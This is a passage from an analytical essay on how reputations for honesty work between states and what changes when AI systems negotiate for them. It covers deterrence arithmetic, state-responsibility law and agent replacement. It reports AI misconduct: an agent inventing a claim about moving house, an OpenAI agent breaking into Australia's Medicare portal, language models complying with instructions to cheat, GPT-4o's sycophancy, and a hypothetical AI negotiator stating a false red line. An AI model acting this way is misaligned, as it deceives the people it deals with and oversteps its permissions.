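Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that the sceptics looked for the wrong evidence. A government's past conduct changes what others believe about its interests, and those beliefs guide their decisions. An official who writes that an opponent "does not care enough to fight" may have reached that view years earlier, after watching the opponent back down, and has no reason to mention that episode again. Press had acknowledged that judging an opponent's interests from its past commitments would be evidence for reputation, but concentrated on whether leaders openly cited past crises. Once a crisis has begun, officials also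 have less reason to discuss the old record, because everyone already knows it and there is new information to discuss, such as troop movements.

Argentina's decision to invade the Falkland Islands in 1982 illustrates how leaders can use another state's record to predict what it will do. The Argentine foreign minister, Costa Mendez, had observed that Britain repeatedly made deals over colonial questions instead of fighting, from the Suez crisis of 1956 to Rhodesia, and the junta was confident that it would do so again. The discussion of Britain's record took place before the invasion, so a historian who read only the papers from the crisis itself would miss it. The example also shows that a record can mislead badly, since Britain sent a task force and retook the islands.

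Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2021), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, reviewed a later wave of books and judged that they had moved the field towards agreement that reputation matters, with a clearer idea of when observers are most likely to use it. That is a fair reading of the evidence on resolve, but the sceptics and their critics have argued much less about honesty. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo treat reputations for honesty mainly as supporting evidence for reputations for resolve. Other scholars had found that states have reputations for honesty, and that reputation affects alliances, government debt and sanctions, so they argue it would be surprising if reputations for resolve did not exist. They made the same case in War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, adding that governments which make concessions to separatist rebels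 are more likely to face further rebellions.

### Why lies between states seem rare

John Mearsheimer, in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), looked for cases of leaders lying to other governments and found surprisingly few. Leaders seemed more inclined to lie to their own citizens. Mearsheimer attributes the scarcity of lies between governments mostly to mistrust, though a theory of reputation would seem to predict it too. When a state's security is at stake, its government believes little of what a rival says, so a lie is unlikely to work. On lesser matters, governments believe each other more readily but have less to gain by lying.

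The two explanations differ on whether rivals believe what they hear. If governments are honest to protect their reputations, their statements should often change rivals' minds, because a reputation for honesty is useful only if it gets them believed. If they are honest because mistrust makes lying pointless, even true statements on vital matters should change few minds.

Some evidence suggests that reputation matters. Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, reports that about half of the inferences British foreign policy officials recorded in documents between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters, which suggests that governments do not ignore what diplomats tell them. But an official can learn from a meeting without trusting anyone's honesty, for example by noticing which demands the other side dropped. And German leaders dismissed Russia's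 true warning in July 1914, as Mearsheimer would expect.

States may also have reasons to avoid lying besides reputation and mistrust. Trager cites Robert Jervis's suggestions that some leaders are reluctant to lie on moral grounds, and that a country that benefits from the international system may avoid lying because the system needs some honest communication to work.

Mearsheimer's finding also rests on the lies that historians know about, which are probably the easiest to expose, such as lies about reservoirs rather than lies about red lines. His definition of lying is also narrow and excludes concealment and misleading emphasis. The French diplomat François de Callières advised in 1716 that a ruler should threaten just before striking, so that the victim has no time to find allies. As Trager points out, a government that followed this advice would mislead others until the last moment,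 though perhaps without strictly lying. States may therefore deceive each other a good deal even if historians find few lies, and the low count is weakest as evidence about red lines.

### When the record belongs to a leader

Many experienced diplomats have thought of honesty as a personal asset. Harold Nicolson, a British diplomat and writer, believed that diplomats once kept a shared estimate of each other's character, a "Stock Market of diplomatic reputation". International relations scholars have usually treated reputation as belonging to the state instead. Renshon and colleagues reviewed 42 prominent works on reputation and found that 69% attributed it to the country and 21% to the leader.

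Who suffers for a lie depends on whether the reputation belongs to the country or to its leader. *Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith, 2002) models a world in which other states believe a diplomatic statement only if the speaker's record is clean. It compares a version in which the record belongs to the country and passes to whoever governs next with one in which it belongs to the leader and a successor starts afresh.

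If the reputation for bluffing belongs to the leader rather than the country, citizens can restore their government's credibility by dismissing a leader who is caught. Because this gives citizens a reason to dismiss the leader, leaders who want to stay in office have an extra reason not to bluff. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy works better when leaders answer to their citizens.

Suppose that the upstream president can gain 3 by stating a false red line, has an even chance of being exposed, expects four more years in office, and doesn't care what happens after that. As before, credibility is worth 1 a year to the government, with a discount factor of 0.9. If exposure ruins the country's record, the president's expected loss is half of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 1.55. This is less than the gain of 3, so the president lies. If exposure ruins only the president's own record,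 citizens can recover about 3.1 by removing the president, and will do so if the harm from the upheaval is smaller than that. If they would, and staying in office is worth 10 to the president, the expected loss from lying is 5, so the president tells the truth.

For a president who cares about the country's long-term interests, however, the permanent loss of the country's credibility, a loss of 4.5, is already enough to deter the lie. Attaching the record to the leader therefore helps most with short-sighted leaders, and only where citizens find out about the lie and have the power to act.

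McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-Specific Punishments*, had applied similar reasoning to cooperation in general. In their model, the leaders of two nations repeatedly decide whether to cooperate or cheat. When one leader cheats, the other nation refuses to cooperate until that leader leaves power, then resumes cooperation with the successor. To restore cooperation, citizens have to replace the leader who cheated. Leaders who are easy for citizens to replace therefore have the most to lose by cheating, and other nations have the most reason to trust them.

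Punishing a leader is easier to keep up than permanently distrusting a whole state. If the downstream ministry punishes only the president, it can trust the next one without forgiving the first, so a president who lies can't count on a fresh start.

### What changes when the leader changes

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used their dispute data to test whether a country loses a reputation for weakness when its leader changes. They compared countries whose leader had backed down and was still in power with countries whose leader had backed down and since left. If the reputation belonged to the leader, the first group should have faced more challenges. They found no statistically detectable difference, which suggests that the reputation stays with the country.

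Renshon and colleagues ran experiments to test whether reputations attach to states or to their leaders. They reasoned that observers, who want accurate predictions, should attach a record to whoever makes the decisions. A rival can learn a good deal about a dictator from a bold stand, but less about the dictator's successor. Replacing a prime minister who is constrained by a party, a parliament and a permanent civil service is less likely to change the country's behaviour.

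In August 2014, Renshon and colleagues had 1,804 Americans read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two crises with B, and whether its present leader had been in charge then. They also varied the leader's control over foreign policy ("complete" or "very little") and the balance of power. Participants then estimated whether A would back down in this dispute.

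Participants put the chance that state A would stand firm at 80% if it had done so before, and at 35% if it had backed down. Most of this effect did not depend on who was in charge. When the leader had complete control, A's history moved the estimates by 51 percentage points if the leader was the same and by 28 if the leader was new. When the leader had very little control, a change of leader reduced the effect by only 16 points, but participants were still attributing some of A's record to the leader.

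A second experiment used a detailed story about the United States and Iran, based on a war game about Iran's nuclear programme. Standing firm in the past raised estimates of Iran's resolve from 32% to 66%. The part of this increase that depended on the leader was 11 points for an influential leader and 5 points for one with little influence. The pattern is the same as in the first experiment, but the leader matters less when participants have more information.

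The participants were members of the American public who read stories that stated how much control the leader had, whereas foreign ministries have to work that out for themselves. Renshon and colleagues expect officials to draw finer distinctions than the public, but did not test any officials. The experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. They again concern resolve rather than lying.

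Like Jonathan Renshon and colleagues, Danielle Lupton sees reputation as partly personal, arguing in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) that leaders acquire their own reputations through what they say and do. Renshon and colleagues also cite studies of trade and sanctions in which relations between countries changed when a leader left, more so under authoritarian governments. Those results fit the idea that a record attaches to whoever has influence over policy. But a new ruler may also bring new policies, and relations could improve for that reason even if other states still hold the country's past against it.

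In Guisinger and Smith's model, the extra restraint on bluffing requires that other states attach the record to the leader and that citizens can remove the leader. These conditions tend to conflict. Leaders whom citizens can remove usually share power with parliaments and parties, so observers should attach more of the record to the country. Rulers who decide everything carry the most personal records, but their citizens usually can't dismiss them. Both conditions are most likely to hold in the foreign and security policy of democracies, where, as Renshon and colleagues note, leaders have more discretion than they do over matters such as interest rates.

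It is also uncertain whether citizens would punish a leader for lying to foreigners. Trager reviews experiments in which voters disapproved of leaders who made public threats and then backed down, and disapproved more when the threat had been specific. But many scholars have questioned how much this disapproval affects real crises. Voters who disapprove may not be thinking about their country's credibility at all. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, found that people also disapprove of foreign leaders who back down, even though their own country's credibility is not at stake. Brutger and Kertzer (2018), in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, observed that there was very little direct evidence that the public cares about reputational costs.

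Most of that research is about public threats. The red line at 30 was stated privately, so upstream citizens would hear of it only if it leaked. They also gained 10 cubic metres of water a second from the lie. Upstream farmers might well re-elect the president who approved it, unless they had begun to lose more from their neighbours' distrust than they gained in water.

### What this predicts for a replaceable negotiator

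The threat of removal deters leaders because they want to stay in office. In McGillivray and Smith's model, the leader who decides to cheat is also the one who loses office. An AI negotiator is easier to remove than a president, but when a ministry approves a false red line and then replaces its AI negotiator, the ministry keeps the water and its own position. If the downstream government resumed trust as soon as the software changed, the ministry could escape the consequences of every lie by replacing its negotiator. The downstream government would do better to distrust officials who have something to lose, or the state.

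The experiments suggest that people would mostly do this anyway when the system has little discretion. If the ministry writes every claim and the AI negotiator only passes it on, the ministry has the influence, and the record should stay with the ministry when the model changes. Honesty, though, depends on who decides whether to tell the truth about a limit, and that may not be whoever set the limit. A ministry might fix the limit at 40 and let the AI negotiator decide how to talk about it. Rivals would then have good reason to attach more of the record to the model, and to revise their expectations when the ministry replaces it. Because some participants gave some weight even to a powerless leader's history, rivals might attach a little of the record to the model even if it had no such discretion.

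The effect of replacing a model should also depend on how closely the new one resembles the old one. Renshon and colleagues point out that if successive leaders come from the same schools and hold similar views, it makes sense to attach the record to the country. The AI equivalent would be a series of models that the same company trained in the same way, or different models working under the same instructions. Switching to another supplier with new instructions is more like bringing in an outsider. Renshon and colleagues also cite research finding that rivals are more likely to test new leaders. A ministry might likewise expect the other side to test a new model by challenging claims that it had stopped challenging from the old one.

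A government could replace its AI negotiator far more often than it replaces human ones. If it did so before every round of talks, its rivals would have almost no time to learn what any one model was like. *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori 2016) finds that a state does not acquire a reputation for resolve that influences later challengers when its willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes. Yet some chance of change makes states invest more in reputation, because a government that may be less willing to fight later can still benefit from having looked tough. By analogy, a rare and unpredictable change of model might leave a reputation for honesty intact or even make it more valuable, while constant changes would make each model's record useless as a guide to the next.

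The state's record could still be useful, because in Sartori's theory of honest diplomacy a reputation doesn't depend on a lasting trait. A state can still have a good name to protect even if its negotiators change every month. This works only if the downstream delegate treats the new model's first red line as the upstream government's latest statement, and doubts it because of what the previous model said.

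## Could a state blame its AI for a lie?

After the leak, the upstream foreign minister could tell the downstream ministry that nobody had ordered the AI negotiator to claim a red line of 30. The minister might say that the system made up this limit even though its instructions gave the true one of 40, and that engineers have since fixed the fault. The downstream ministry could not simply dismiss this explanation, because language models do make things up. In Anthropic's staff market, for example, a Claude agent claimed that it was busy moving house, and nobody is known to have told it to say so.

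On one view, blaming the AI should make no difference. The AI negotiator speaks for the state, so the state is responsible for every statement it makes, and a lie does full damage to the state's reputation. Replacing the software would not repair that damage, much as countries that had backed down continued to face more challenges after they changed leaders. On the other view, a false statement by an AI can be a malfunction, like a wrong reading from a broken river gauge, and nobody doubts a government's honesty because its gauge broke. If rivals accept this, a lie damages a state's reputation less when an AI tells it than when an ambassador does.

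In the river example, the lie gained the upstream government 3 and carried an expected loss of 4.5. If the downstream ministry is as likely as not to believe the AI malfunctioned, the expected loss halves to 2.25 and the government does better by lying. If the chance is one in three, the expected loss is 3, and the government does equally well by lying or being honest.

### Telling an order from a fault

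Blaming the AI doesn't help a state if its rival punishes unintended falsehoods and ordered lies alike, and such a rival has no need to tell them apart. But a rival that forgives unintended falsehoods has to recognise them, or it will forgive ordered lies too.

The downstream government has some clues about whether a false statement was deliberate. Random faults should hurt the upstream government about as often as they help it, so an AI negotiator that misquotes limits by accident should sometimes offer 45 when the cabinet would stop at 40. If ten false statements are discovered and all ten favour the upstream side, the odds against that being chance are about a thousand to one. But a single false red line can't show a pattern, and an AI built to get a good price may make errors that favour its own side even if nobody ordered it to lie.

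The government's own behaviour is another clue. A government that reports a fault before anyone else notices gives up a gain that a deliberate liar would have kept. An admission after a leak is much less convincing. The downstream ministry could ask for the extra water back before accepting the excuse, but that wouldn't be enough to deter lying. A liar that gains 3 and is caught half the time still comes out 1.5 ahead on average if it only has to return the 3. To remove the temptation at those odds, it would have to return at least twice what it gained, ignoring any delay in returning it.

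### A breach in Australia and a refund in Canada

No government is publicly known to have excused a diplomatic lie by blaming its AI, so the evidence on whom people blame comes from other kinds of AI misconduct. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September, he said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

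Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He held the company responsible even though its agent had misbehaved and the company had not ordered a break-in. Much of his anger was about what people at OpenAI did afterwards. He said the company took "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

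This is evidence that a government will blame the principal for something its agent did unprompted, but weaker evidence that governments blame intended and unintended acts equally. If Australia had found that a foreign ministry ordered the same intrusion, it would presumably have treated it as a hostile act. OpenAI, unlike a rival state, is also a company that Australia can regulate.

A small claim in Canada tested the malfunction excuse more directly. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about claiming a reduced fare for bereaved travellers, and the airline refused his request for a partial refund. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told him it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt sued. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia understood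 the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, as Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* explains, so he did not have to show that anyone at the airline meant to deceive him. The airline owed him a duty of care, it carelessly gave him misleading information, and he lost money by relying on it. He was awarded about 812 Canadian dollars. The case suggests that a foreign ministry could ask whether the other government took reasonable care to stop its AI from saying false things, rather than whether it intended the falsehood.

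### The price of strict blame

The simplest policy for the downstream ministry is strict blame, where it treats every exposed falsehood as a lie by the state. The upstream government can then no longer use its AI negotiator as an excuse, so it has a reason to test the system carefully. But an honest government loses its good name as soon as its system makes a serious mistake.

Those mistakes weaken deterrence just as the earlier false accusations did, and the same formula applies. The table keeps the other river figures and compares three policies for an AI negotiator whose honest errors come to light in either 1% or 5% of years.

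| What the downstream ministry does when a falsehood is exposed | Expected loss from lying, 1% errors | Expected loss from lying, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes every time | 4.05 | 2.79 |
| Investigates, and punishes 80% of ordered lies and 20% of errors | 3.52 | 3.22 |
| Cannot tell them apart, and punishes half of each | 2.11 | 1.65 |

Strict blame deters best when the system rarely errs. If the system errs in 5% of years, strict blame no longer deters a lie worth 3, but a ministry that investigates well still does. Strict blame breaks even at an error rate of about 4%. An honest government with the less reliable system would keep its good name for an average of 20 years under strict blame and 100 years if the ministry investigates. Guessing is worse than strict blame in both columns.

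The second row assumes an investigator who is right four times out of five. The upstream government holds the instructions, the transcripts and the software, and after a lie it has a strong reason to alter them. A downstream ministry that relies on what that government chooses to show may be closer to the third row than it thinks.

### Lies that nobody orders

The lies discussed so far were either ordered or accidental, but a minister can also get an AI to lie by asking it for something else. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied how people instruct machines when cheating pays in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In their main task, participants earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. Some reported the rolls themselves and others left the reporting to a machine.

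Some participants who delegated wrote explicit rules for what the AI should report for each roll. Others chose the examples it would learn from, or set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Only those who wrote rules had to spell out any lie. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were when they set a goal. Participants also asked for more cheating when they chose training examples, and these effects held whether delegation was optional or required.

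Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for large language models and for human agents. People did not always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked the humans, but the machines were far more likely to carry out an instruction to cheat fully. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, warned in its summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, that people request dishonesty from AI systems and that the systems are prone to comply.

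Dice games for small sums are very different from treaty negotiations, and officials work under lawyers and record-keeping rules that the participants did not have. Still, the result about goals weakens the case for excusing lies that nobody ordered. An upstream minister could tell the AI negotiator to get the water release as low as possible and never mention lying. If the system then invents a red line, the leaked instructions will contain no order to lie, and the minister may sincerely feel innocent. If a rival punished only explicit orders, governments would learn to give their AI negotiators goals instead.

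The test from *Moffatt* works better in this case. A government that sets an aggressive goal, knows that such goals tend to produce false statements and does nothing to prevent them has not taken reasonable care. A written ban on lying would not be enough to show reasonable care. Köbis and colleagues found that bans often fail, so the downstream ministry would want to know whether anyone had tested this one.

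### Whose act is it in law?

International law mostly supports the mouthpiece view. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted the general rules on when a state must answer for a wrong. Under its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (text available from the Centre for International Law), a state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

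International law attributes to a state the conduct of any of its organs, such as a foreign ministry, and of any company or other body that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Under Article 7, this applies even if the organ or body exceeds its authority or disobeys its instructions. The Commission's commentary, *State responsibility*, adds that a state cannot avoid attribution by citing the instructions it gave, even if other parts of the government have disowned the conduct.

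The commentary traces this rule partly to 1898, when Italy, in a dispute with Peru, asked Britain and Spain for their opinions. Spain answered that any other rule would end up authorising abuse, because in most cases nobody could prove whether an agent had acted on orders. The downstream ministry faces the same problem of proof with the leaked red line, and under the rule the state is to blame whether or not it ordered the act.

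These rules fit software a little awkwardly because an act of state must involve an action or omission by a human being or group, according to the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The officials who chose the AI negotiator and let it speak probably satisfy that requirement. A government that hired an outside firm to run the system might have a stronger case for denying responsibility. Under the commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally bear the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. But if the state has effective control over the operation, their conduct is attributable to it even when they ignore an instruction. And a firm that national law empowers to negotiate for a government may be exercising governmental authority, in which case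 Article 7 applies.

A state would also struggle to argue that the fault was beyond anyone's control. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation, unless the state helped to cause the situation or had assumed the risk. A ministry that used a language model in talks, knowing that such models make things up, arguably did both.

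The conduct must also breach an obligation, and this condition is harder to meet. The 2001 Articles do not themselves forbid lying, and a state that lies about its red line in ordinary bargaining may break no rule. In that case, the law attributes the lie to the state but imposes no penalty.

The legal position changes if the lie leads to a treaty. Under Article 49 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state may invoke fraud to invalidate its consent if another negotiating state's fraudulent conduct induced it to sign. The article does not define fraudulent conduct, and the upstream government would say that negotiators normally posture about their limits. A false claim about the reservoir would make a stronger case for fraud.

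If the upstream government blamed a malfunction for the claim about the reservoir, the downstream ministry could turn to Article 48, on error. This lets a state withdraw its consent to a treaty if it wrongly assumed a fact that was an essential basis of that consent. The ministry would not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it, so calling the lie a malfunction would not save the treaty. It would lose this right if it helped to cause the error or if the circumstances should have put it on notice. It could also lose the right to invoke either fraud or error if it carried on as though the treaty were valid after learning the truth. Even if the ministry got out of a treaty that promises 30 cubic metres, it would still need a new agreement to get 40.

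Article 7 also limits an AI negotiator's power to commit its own state. It describes who can represent a state in concluding a treaty, and it uses the word "person" throughout. That person must either produce a document known as full powers or have a role that makes one unnecessary. On an ordinary reading, an AI negotiator cannot hold full powers, so a human still has to sign. Article 47 makes that signature hard to undo. Suppose the cabinet privately forbids its envoy to accept more than 40, but the AI negotiator settles at 45 and the envoy signs. The government cannot get out of the agreement by revealing the restriction, because a restriction on a representative's authority counts only if the other side was told about it beforehand.

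A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to court over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. During 1974 the French president and ministers said publicly that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last. Australia's attorney-general thought these statements fell "far short of an undertaking". The International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed. It held that a public declaration made with the intention to be bound is binding even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. Since France had bound itself to stop, the Court found nothing left to decide.

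An AI negotiator's promise to release 40 cubic metres every summer would probably not bind its state by itself. Under the International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), a declaration binds a state only if it is clear and specific and comes from an authority with the power to make it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power automatically, and a state may authorise other persons to speak for it in particular fields. The Commission describes a 1952 note from Colombia's foreign minister about Venezuela's sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was void in Colombian law because the minister had no authority to make such a commitment, yet Colombia never challenged its validity internationally.

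A foreign minister who wanted other states to believe the AI negotiator could use the same rule to give up the malfunction excuse in advance. The minister would publicly declare that the state will answer for every factual statement the system makes, whether or not anyone intended it, and say what the state will pay if one proves false. The state could not then revoke the promise arbitrarily, but only a court with jurisdiction, or the state's concern for its reputation, could make it pay.

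### Adlai Stevenson and the Bay of Pigs

With the malfunction excuse, a government blames the agent for its own lie. A government can also keep the agent honest and lie to it. On 15 April 1961, two days before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, Cuban exiles working for the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) flew bombers from Nicaragua and attacked Cuban airfields. The planes bore the markings of Cuba's own air force. Another exile landed a similar plane in Miami and posed as a defector.

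That afternoon Cuba's foreign minister accused the United States at the UN. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, denied it. He held up a photograph of the plane in Miami, pointed to its Cuban markings, and said the pilots had defected from Fidel Castro's air force. Stevenson believed this. A CIA officer and Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, had briefed him a week earlier, but Schlesinger later admitted they had probably been too vague. The State Department officials who checked the cover story for him did not know the truth either. When he learned it, he sent Washington an angry cable.

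Stevenson therefore did not lie, but his government lied through him. According to Schlesinger, Kennedy had earlier called Stevenson's integrity and credibility a great national asset and wanted nothing done to endanger them. But a government also has the most to gain from deceiving an envoy with such a reputation, because listeners who would doubt the government may believe the envoy.

The damage spread beyond the officials who had arranged the deception. Stevenson kept his post, and in October 1962 he showed the Security Council genuine aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, brought up the false picture of 1961 and dismissed the new ones. Stevenson challenged the Soviet Union to let a UN team visit the sites, rather than asking the Council to rely on his word.

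An AI negotiator would be easier to mislead than Stevenson was. He could question his briefers, read the newspapers and cable his superiors, and he could have resigned in public. The AI negotiator may know only what the ministry has put in its files about the reservoir. If those files give a false limit, the system could repeat it and still pass a test of whether it believes its own words. The downstream delegate would have to check what the ministry told the system, as well as whether the system tells the truth. Until the delegate can do that, a spotless record for the AI negotiator mainly makes a false limit from the upstream ministry more convincing.

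## What happens to a reputation when the agent is updated, replaced or copied?

A spotless record takes years to build, and a ministry may not keep one AI negotiator for that long. If the experiments on leaders are a guide, rivals will attribute part of a state's record to its agent when the agent has some discretion, and that part can be lost when the agent is replaced. Replacing the agent would hardly matter if the downstream ministry held every lie against the upstream state alone.

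### Routine replacement

Governments will often replace an AI negotiator for reasons unrelated to its honesty, as the State Department did with the model behind StateChat. Suppose the downstream ministry treats each replacement as a fresh start and ignores what the old agent did. Let *h* be the chance in each round that a replacement wipes the record in this way. A liar who would have faced distrust for ever now faces it only until the next wipe, because after that a liar and an honest government are in the same position. The expected loss from a lie becomes

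*p·v·d(1 − h) / (1 − d(1 − h))*

This is the earlier formula for permanent distrust, with *d(1 − h)* in place of *d*. The table keeps the other river figures.

| Chance of a wipe each year | Average time between wipes | Expected loss from lying | Does a lie worth 3 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.50 | No |
| 2% | 50 years | 3.74 | No |
| 4.8% | 21 years | 3.00 | Breaks even |
| 10% | 10 years | 2.13 | Yes |
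| 25% | 4 years | 1.04 | Yes |
| 50% | 2 years | 0.41 | Yes |

Honesty stops being the better choice once *h* exceeds about 4.8%, or one wipe in 21 years. Few ambassadors stay in one post that long, so a reputation that belonged only to ambassadors would not deter this lie either. Reputation can still deter it in human diplomacy because the state keeps much of the record when an ambassador leaves.

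If the state changed AI models every year, most of the record would have to attach to the state itself. The part attached to the model would deter nothing, because it would be gone before the next round. A lying state loses an expected 4.5 if it is permanently distrusted, so the downstream ministry would have to hold at least two-thirds of each lie against the state to deter a lie worth 3.

### Replacing an agent after a lie

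A government can also replace its AI negotiator because the agent was caught lying. To keep the government from escaping distrust, the downstream ministry can put every new agent on probation, disbelieving it for a fixed time.

If we ignore routine replacements for now, a government that replaces an agent as soon as it is caught lying suffers only the new agent's probation. Like any temporary distrust, this probation must last at least 11 years to deter a lie worth 3.

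Honest newcomers have to go through the same 11-year probation. If rivals always believed a government's first AI negotiator, starting on its first day, that would have a present value of 10 to the government. Probation removes almost 6.9 of this, even though the government has done nothing wrong. The downstream ministry also loses, because it spends 11 years ignoring forecasts that may be true.

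Routine replacements make probation less effective because they also force honest governments to restart it. With a 2% chance of replacement each year, probation must last 13 years to deter the lie, and with a 4% chance it must last 20. Above 4.8%, no length of probation is enough to deter it.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed a similar problem on the early internet, where people banned from a forum could come back under a new name. In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each player cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheaters get nothing. If only one player cheats, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done, but any player can take a new name for free. After each round, some players leave for good and genuine newcomers take their places.

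If players could not change names, they could cooperate with everyone except recent cheats, and cheating would not be worthwhile. When players can change names freely, a cheat can gain the payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. Players can discourage this by requiring newcomers to cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better than this when there are many players who occasionally make mistakes. By their formula, treating newcomers this way loses about 5% of the benefits of full cooperation if a tenth of the players leave each round, and about 14% if a quarter do. The loss from distrusting newcomers therefore rises with turnover, which is a problem for AI negotiators because the technology changes every few months.

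Distrusting newcomers only after somebody had cheated would do less harm, but in a large group somebody nearly always has. The downstream ministry has an easier task because it faces one government and knows which government each newcomer represents. It can distrust only agents that a government brings in after being caught in a lie, which spares honest newcomers. But then it is holding the lie against the state again, and it would have to reject the excuse that the old software was at fault.

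Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee for each new name. In the river example, the upstream government would pay about 6.7 whenever it introduced a new agent. An honest newcomer would lose roughly as much as it would under probation, but the downstream government would receive the money and could use the newcomer's forecasts at once. But a fee high enough to deter a rich state might keep a poor one from using an AI negotiator at all.

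Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents that sell services. In their model, an agent's record consists of a score, which reflects how good its reviews are, and a maturity, which reflects how much evidence supports the score. An agent that cheats and keeps its name gets a lower score but keeps its maturity, while one that takes a new name loses both. Gatta and colleagues therefore treat losing a name as the stronger punishment.

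A government that can keep or replace an agent caught lying will choose whichever option brings the milder punishment. If the downstream ministry distrusts a caught agent for five years and a newcomer for 11, the upstream government will keep the caught agent. The 11-year probation then burdens honest newcomers without deterring anyone from lying.

Gatta and colleagues also point out that a good record makes cheating more tempting, because customers entrust more money to a well-regarded agent. A false statement is likewise more useful when it comes from someone with a good reputation, like Stevenson.

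### When behaviour changes and the name does not

All of this assumes that the downstream ministry knows when an agent has changed. In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the result as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

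The company finished releasing the new version on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had not proactively announced the change because it expected users to find it subtle. It had also missed the problem before release. Its automated test results looked good, and early users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

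Flattery is different from lying, but the episode shows that retraining can change what a system tells people without anyone intending it. Millions of conversations a day helped expose the change within a weekend. A downstream delegate who talks to an AI negotiator a few times a year would be much less likely to notice a small shift towards bluffing.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. If rivals treated each such update as a fresh start, *h* would be close to 1 in a yearly round. If they judged the model by its name alone, they would credit the new version with honesty that only the old one had shown. The rollback also shows that software has an advantage over an ambassador, because a ministry can restore the exact version that dealt honestly for years. That version's old record is good evidence again as long as its instructions are also the same.

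Engineers have begun to ask how much of an agent can change before it becomes a different agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent's identity by its stored memory and unfinished work, so the agent can survive a change of model. This definition suits someone who wants a task finished, but a rival state wants to know whether the agent will tell the truth. A new model with the old one's memory would have a record of its promises but might be more likely to break them.

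Some agents also keep learning while they work, so there may be no clear moment of replacement. *Governable Individuals* (2026) argues that none of the existing schemes it reviews defines an identity that survives continual learning. It proposes fixing the limits of an agent's authority at the start, requiring a signature to widen them, and auditing everything else. The downstream ministry could then check whether the agent had gained the authority to offer more water. But an agent can become less honest without gaining authority, so the ministry would have to look for that change in the audit.

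### How names outlive their members

Firms face a version of this problem, because customers keep trusting a firm's name even as its owners and staff change. In *Corporate culture and economic theory*, Kreps (1990) offered an explanation in which the name is an asset that one owner can sell to the next. A summary on edegan.com, *Kreps (1990)* (2016), gives a worked example.

Suppose an owner runs a firm for one year and earns 1 by treating a customer honestly or 2 by cheating. An owner with no future in the business would cheat. But suppose each owner buys the firm's name from the previous owner and can sell it to the next, and customers trust only names with clean records. Cheating then earns 1 more but makes the name worthless, so an owner who is about to retire will still be honest if a clean name sells for more than 1.

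The summary also lists weaknesses in the model. Trust in the name rests only on everyone's expectations, so if customers expect cheating, the name is worthless and owners do cheat. The model doesn't explain how the price of a name is set.

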